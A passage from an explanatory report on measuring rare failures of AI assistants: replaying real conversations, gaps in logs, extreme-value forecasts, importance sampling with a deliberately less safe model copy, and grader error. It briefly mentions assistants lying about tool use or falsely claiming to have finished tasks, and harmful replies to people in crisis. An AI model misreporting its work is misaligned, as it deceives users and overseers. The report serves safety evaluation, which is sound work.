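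Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software and the real product's, which they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem, because search results and files may have changed since the original conversation. In a separate trial with coding agents, a language model imitated the tools. Once this model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, another model could no longer tell the imitated results from real ones.

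So changes in users mattered less than one might expect, at least between two models released within months of each other. That may not hold for a model with major new abilities. While a single model was in use, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, though OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods. The researchers conclude that the most recent conversations would probably give better forecasts than conversations from the longer periods they sampled.

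### The test with public conversations

Researchers outside the large companies can't replay private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which is also training data for many of the user simulators. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

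Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to more models and looked at where it failed. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when people seldom used chatbots for agentic work.

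WildChat also probably contains few people in crisis. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll had expected such volunteers to share less of their sensitive use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so long conversations like those in Anthropic's most vulnerable group must be scarce. The sample is also small for measuring rare failures. At GPT-5.4's real rate, 100,000 replies would include about four cases of unsafe help with self-harm.

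### People and conversations missing from the logs

OpenAI's own logs also have gaps. The main study left out people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, which people may choose because the subject is private. It also left out business accounts, OpenAI's employees, its coding product and the programming interface that other companies use to build on its models. For technical reasons, it excluded every conversation with an attached file. Someone confused about their medication might well send a photo of it, and the study would miss that conversation.

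The effect of missing conversations depends on how much they differ from the logged ones. Suppose that 10% of conversations are missing, and that signs of a crisis appear in 0.1% of the rest. If crises are three times as common among the missing conversations, the true share is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.3% = 0.12%, slightly higher than the share in the logs. If hostile users are ten times as common among the missing conversations because they strongly prefer temporary chats, over half of them are missing from the logs. A behaviour that occurs only in the missing conversations never appears in the logs, so reweighting can't recover it.

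These multipliers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The accuracy figures for Deployment Simulation don't help estimate them, because Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts against real traffic with the same exclusions. A forecast could match that traffic perfectly and still be wrong about the users who were excluded.

Replay also leaves out how people respond to the new model. It stops after that model's first reply, because the next message in the log was written to the old one. Suppose the old assistant told someone that a symptom was nothing to worry about and the person said thanks, but the new one tells them to go to hospital. Some people would go and others would argue, as the simulated patients did in the trials of health chatbots, but the log contains only the thanks. In early experiments, the researchers found that simulating further turns didn't noticeably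 improve their forecasts. That is reassuring about the average over 20 categories, but it doesn't rule out failures that build up over a hundred exchanges.

### A failure once in ten million conversations

Even if the logs have no gaps, replay can find only failures that occur often enough to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A million replays would have only about a one in ten chance of including it (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%), and by the rule of three a developer would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. A product with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily.

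A behaviour that appears only once in the sample may go unnoticed. When the researchers tested for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that the audit would reliably find any that appeared at least ten times. Finding nothing new in 700,000 conversations therefore ruled out only behaviours that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies.

OpenAI estimates that replaying real conversations can detect failures it already knows to look for if they occur in at least about one in 200,000 messages. Failures with distressed users can easily be rarer. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, 200,000 replays would include about 20 of them, and a model that mishandles 5% of those would be expected to fail once. Twenty examples would also be far too few for training, so a developer who wanted to train on real conversation openings would have to search the logs for such users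 instead of sampling at random.

Williams and colleagues similarly suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily for measurement and correcting for this afterwards. They warn that this wouldn't help if a failure came from a new ability that people had no reason to use in the old conversations.

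## Statistical estimates of failures too rare to observe

Replaying real conversations can detect known kinds of failure down to about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, a developer has to estimate the rate without expecting to observe any. Since early 2025, several groups have adapted statistical methods for rare events to language models. Whether these methods help with simulated users depends on what makes a failure rare.

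### Unusual messages and unusual replies

An assistant generates each reply partly at random, so a message that gets thousands of good replies can still get a harmful one. Let p(x) be the probability of a harmful reply to message x. The overall failure rate is the average of p(x) over the messages people send.

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in different ways. If one message in a million always gets a harmful reply, a tester has to find that message, and a user simulator has to be able to write it. If every message instead has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply, almost any set of users will do, however unrealistic, but the tester needs a huge number of replies.

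Some requests produce failures more often than others. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 replies to each request with ordinary random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

Phi-4's chance of replying harmfully to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes also depended on the wording. It was about one in a million for the original request and 19% for the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A simulator that reproduces people's intent but not their wording could therefore misjudge p(x) by orders of magnitude.

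### Extrapolating from the riskiest messages

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast the riskiest message in a much larger deployment:

1. They collect between 100 and 1,000 test messages.
2. They measure p(x) for each one, even if it is far too small to show up in a single reply. Mostly they calculate the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.
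3. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
4. They fit a straight line, ln(share of messages scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
5. They extend the line to the number of messages expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. The highest values drawn from a wide range of distributions follow one of three standard shapes, and the method assumes the Gumbel shape.

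Suppose the riskiest message in 100 has a probability p of 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. If the straight-line trend holds, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in messages. The forecast p is then about 0.2% for the riskiest message in 10,000, 1.7% in 100,000 and 6.5% in a million. The developer gets this warning even though the 1,000 test messages would probably produce no harmful replies.

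The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the test messages instead of the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

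In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each request and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to a factor of 1.5.

The method assumes that test messages and future messages come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote all the requests. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the method predicts failures on more messages from the same writer. Jones and colleagues suggest using past conversations or a small beta test instead, and they warn that adversaries may adapt to the model.

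A small, separate group of users can make the forecast wrong even when the assumption holds. Suppose one user in 100,000 has a kind of delusion that the assistant mishandles half the time. A test with 1,000 messages has a 1% chance of including such a person, so the ten highest scores almost certainly come from other people, and the line describes only them. But a million users would include about ten people with the delusion. A larger test would eventually include some of them if it used real messages, but not if it used a simulator that never writes such users.

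### Sampling from a less safe copy

For unusual replies, Angell and colleagues estimate p(x) one message at a time. They modify a copy of the target model to misbehave more often and use it as the proposal distribution. They then give each harmful reply an importance weight, which is the target model's probability of writing it divided by the copy's. A tester can calculate both probabilities because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write, but nobody can calculate them for a real person's messages.

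The researchers make the copy by averaging the model's internal activations over harmful examples, subtracting the average over harmless ones, and adding the difference to the activations while the model writes. A copy that differs too much from the original model gives very uneven weights, so they have the copy write the opening of a reply and the original model finish it. They use a tenth of the requests to choose when to switch and how much of the difference to add.

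Suppose p(x) is one in 10,000. A tester who samples 500 replies from the target has a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful. If the copy misbehaves 20% of the time, about 100 of 500 replies sampled from it will be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches p(x).

In the experiments, this method used 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling to produce matching estimates. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. The reference estimates used 10,000 replies per request, which would contain only one harmful reply on average at a failure rate of one in 10,000.

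### Sampling without changing the model

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the target model. They start many replies at once and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups, at first by the model's internal activations and later by a harm score. At each pause, they copy some replies and drop others until the groups are about the same size, and adjust the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

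For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished replies look harmless and 10 look worrying. The method generates 500 continuations from each group. Each harmless-looking reply has a weight of 0.99/500 = 0.00198, and each worrying one has a weight of 0.01/500 = 0.00002. If five of the worrying replies and none of the others turn out harmful, the estimated rate of harmful replies is 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001.

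The reduction in samples was modest. In one test, a small story-writing model produced something toxic about once in 80,000 tries. The best settings needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the harm score alone needed 2.6 times as many as plain sampling, and grouping at random needed more than five times as many.

Liu and colleagues report that their best settings beat the less safe copy on this task, with average estimates off from the reference rate by 1% to 4%, compared with 35% for the copy. Those averages can't rank the methods, because individual runs varied so much that chance alone would put an average over 40 runs off by about 25% for Weighted Ensemble and nearly 50% for the less safe copy. The variation between runs is more informative, and it implies that the copy would have needed about 1.6 times as many samples as plain sampling on this task, whereas its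 developers found that it needed fewer.

A second comparison used harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B and a copy meant to be less safe. On disinformation, the copy gave harmful replies 2.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the original. The copy wasn't less safe in this setup, so this was a poor test of the method.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. When the researchers widened their definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, the less safe copy's estimate was 58% too low, because its samples were concentrated on stories that met the old definition. The Weighted Ensemble estimates that used internal activations stayed within about 2%.

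Both methods take the user's message as given. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend theirs to whole conversations by having a simulator write the user's later messages. The weights would cover only the assistant's turns, so anything the simulator got wrong about people would remain in the estimate.

### Searching for rare messages

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a randomly generated prompt causes an extreme reply. They turn 200 random numbers into a prompt of about 40 tokens, using a small language model's map of which tokens are similar. From 1,000 such prompts, they keep the 100 that cause the most extreme replies, and the least extreme of those replies sets a threshold. They make small random changes to the 100 prompts, keep only the changes whose replies stay above the threshold, and repeat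 with a higher threshold.

Each round accounts for a factor of ten. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the reply-length threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. About a third of the last set of prompts produced replies that reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and plain sampling would have found about one example with the same number.

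The method needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies, but its estimates depend heavily on how it generates the prompts. Nemotron Nano 9B, a small open model, produced replies longer than 20,000 tokens for 55% of prompts built with its own token map and for 0.9% of those built with another model's. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They tested only for overlong and repetitive replies, not harmful ones. A developer could run the same search over simulated users, but would learn the failure rate among those users, not among people.

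A search that finds no failures can also make a model look safer than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies inputs that occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Methods that search directly for such inputs often find none and estimate their probability as exactly zero. Common measures of error become infinite or undefined at zero, so the paper proposes one that stays finite and lets a developer choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates of risk than overestimates. This choice can change which method ranks best. In tests on small models, the paper's own method often did best when the two errors were weighted about equally, while an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised much more. For catastrophic failures, a developer might reasonably prefer the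 older method.

### Finding typical examples

Developers often need the rare replies themselves, for instance to train a monitor. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether current methods can produce typical examples of such replies. For each of 20 messages from WildChat, they sampled 50 million replies from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They used simple text rules to find replies that showed behaviours such as swearing or using a Chinese character, some as rare as one reply in 100,000. They then compared these real examples with the output of samplers built to show the same behaviour at least 10% of the time.

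None of the samplers both used little compute and stayed close to the true examples across the 21 tasks. In one task, the model very rarely swears while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged". The table shows how far three samplers' outputs were from the true examples, measured by forward KL divergence with a cap on each example's contribution.

| Sampler | Model runs needed to build it | Forward KL (nats, maximum about 50) |
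|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on true examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 |
| Best of several prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 |
| Steered by changing activations | 33,000 | 50.0 |

The fine-tuned model wrote plausible explanations containing a swear word, while the steered model wrote gibberish containing one. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, correcting a gap of 3.1 nats takes about 22 samples, and correcting a gap of 25 nats takes about 70 billion. Angell and colleagues also use steering to make their less safe copy, though they combine it with the original model. In PosteriorBench, that combination narrowed the gap for every sampler it was tried on.

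When a language model is told to play a distressed user, its messages may be as far from typical users' messages as the low-compute samplers' replies are from typical replies. The benchmark can measure the samplers' gap because it has a billion labelled replies for comparison, but nobody has a comparable collection of messages from people in crisis. Xun and colleagues note that the same approach could cover a user simulator and an assistant together, to find the messages that lead to a failure. A perfect sampler would then find the messages with which simulated users typically cause the failure, but real users' messages could still differ.

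### Sampling real content with a classifier

Pinterest measures rare behaviour in real traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of views that go to posts that break a given rule. A classifier gives each post a risk score. The chance of sampling a post is proportional to its views multiplied by that score, plus a small constant so that every viewed post has some chance. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the researchers divide each result by the post's sampling probability, which they know because they set it.

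In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. In a simulation, relying too heavily on the classifier made the estimate less precise. When the risk scores were raised to the fourth power, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores because a few low-scored posts had very large weights. A badly outdated classifier widened the interval by 63% but did not bias the estimate.

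A developer could sample conversations in the same way. Suppose 100 of a million conversations involve a crisis, and a classifier flags 10,000 conversations, including 80 of the 100. The developer reads 5,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 of the other 990,000. The flagged sample contains about 40 crises, each with a weight of 2, so it contributes about 80 to the estimate. The unflagged sample has a 90% chance of containing none of the 20 missed crises, which leaves the estimate at about 80. If it contains one, that conversation has a weight of 198, and the estimate rises to about 280. The estimate is right on average, but probably far off in any one study. Even so, the developer has about 40 real crises to study, compared with about one from a random sample of 10,000.

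Dividing the traffic into groups can also help. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combined this with importance sampling to estimate the error rate of a handwriting classifier that was wrong 1% of the time. With 100 labels, their method was nine times as efficient as random sampling. But they allocated labels to each group in proportion to its size. Under that rule, a crisis group that makes up 0.1% of traffic would get only ten of 10,000 labels. A developer interested in crises should give that group far more labels and correct for the oversampling using the group's known share of traffic.

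### When the grader is wrong once in 1,000

Finding more rare cases doesn't help if the labels are unreliable. If a grader catches a fraction r of true cases and wrongly flags a fraction f of the others, Dobi and colleagues give the rate it reports as

reported rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000, and the grader catches every case but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a million conversations, it flags the 10 real failures and about 1,000 harmless conversations. The reported rate is about 0.101%, roughly 100 times the true rate, and only about 1% of the flags are correct. If the grader missed half the real failures, the reported rate would still be about 0.1%.

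Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

true rate = (reported rate − f)/(r − f).

At such low rates, the correction needs an extremely precise value of f. If f is really 0.1%, a developer who believes it is 0.095% will get a corrected rate six times too high, and one who believes it is 0.105% will get a negative rate. To be 95% sure of getting within a factor of two of the true rate, the developer would have to measure f on more than 100 million conversations already known to be harmless. It is much less work to have a more careful reviewer read the 1,010 flagged conversations. That works only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the grader, and at Pinterest most false flags were borderline cases, which are hard for anyone to judge.

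Grader errors can distort the estimate even more with a less safe copy. In the earlier example with 500 replies, the 400 harmless ones have an average weight of 1.25. Wrongly flagging one of them adds, on average, 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate.

### Which methods can correct simulated users?

Of these methods, only classifier-guided sampling measures how often real people behave in a given way, and it needs real traffic.

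| Method | Source of rarity | What it gives with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value forecasting | Unusual messages | The worst case to expect from more of the same simulated users |
| Less safe copy, Weighted Ensemble | Unusual replies | The chance of failure for each simulated message |
| Search in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails* | Unusual messages | The failure rate under whatever distribution the tester defines |
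| Classifier-guided sampling of real traffic | Both | Real shares, with which to reweight the simulated users |

Using the real share of each kind of user corrects the mix of simulated users, but it doesn't correct how the simulator writes each kind's messages. To address that problem, the developer needs real messages, either to test the assistant on directly or to train a better simulator.

These methods can be combined when the messages are real. Suppose a developer uses a classifier to find 40 real crisis messages, and the assistant fails in one of every 1,000 replies to such messages. One reply to each message would probably contain no failures, but 500 replies to each would contain about 20. For rarer failures, using a less safe copy of the assistant could reduce the number of replies needed. But more replies can't make up for having messages from only 40 people. If all the failures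 came from a kind of message that one person in 100 sends during a crisis, there would be a 67% chance that none of the 40 had sent it.
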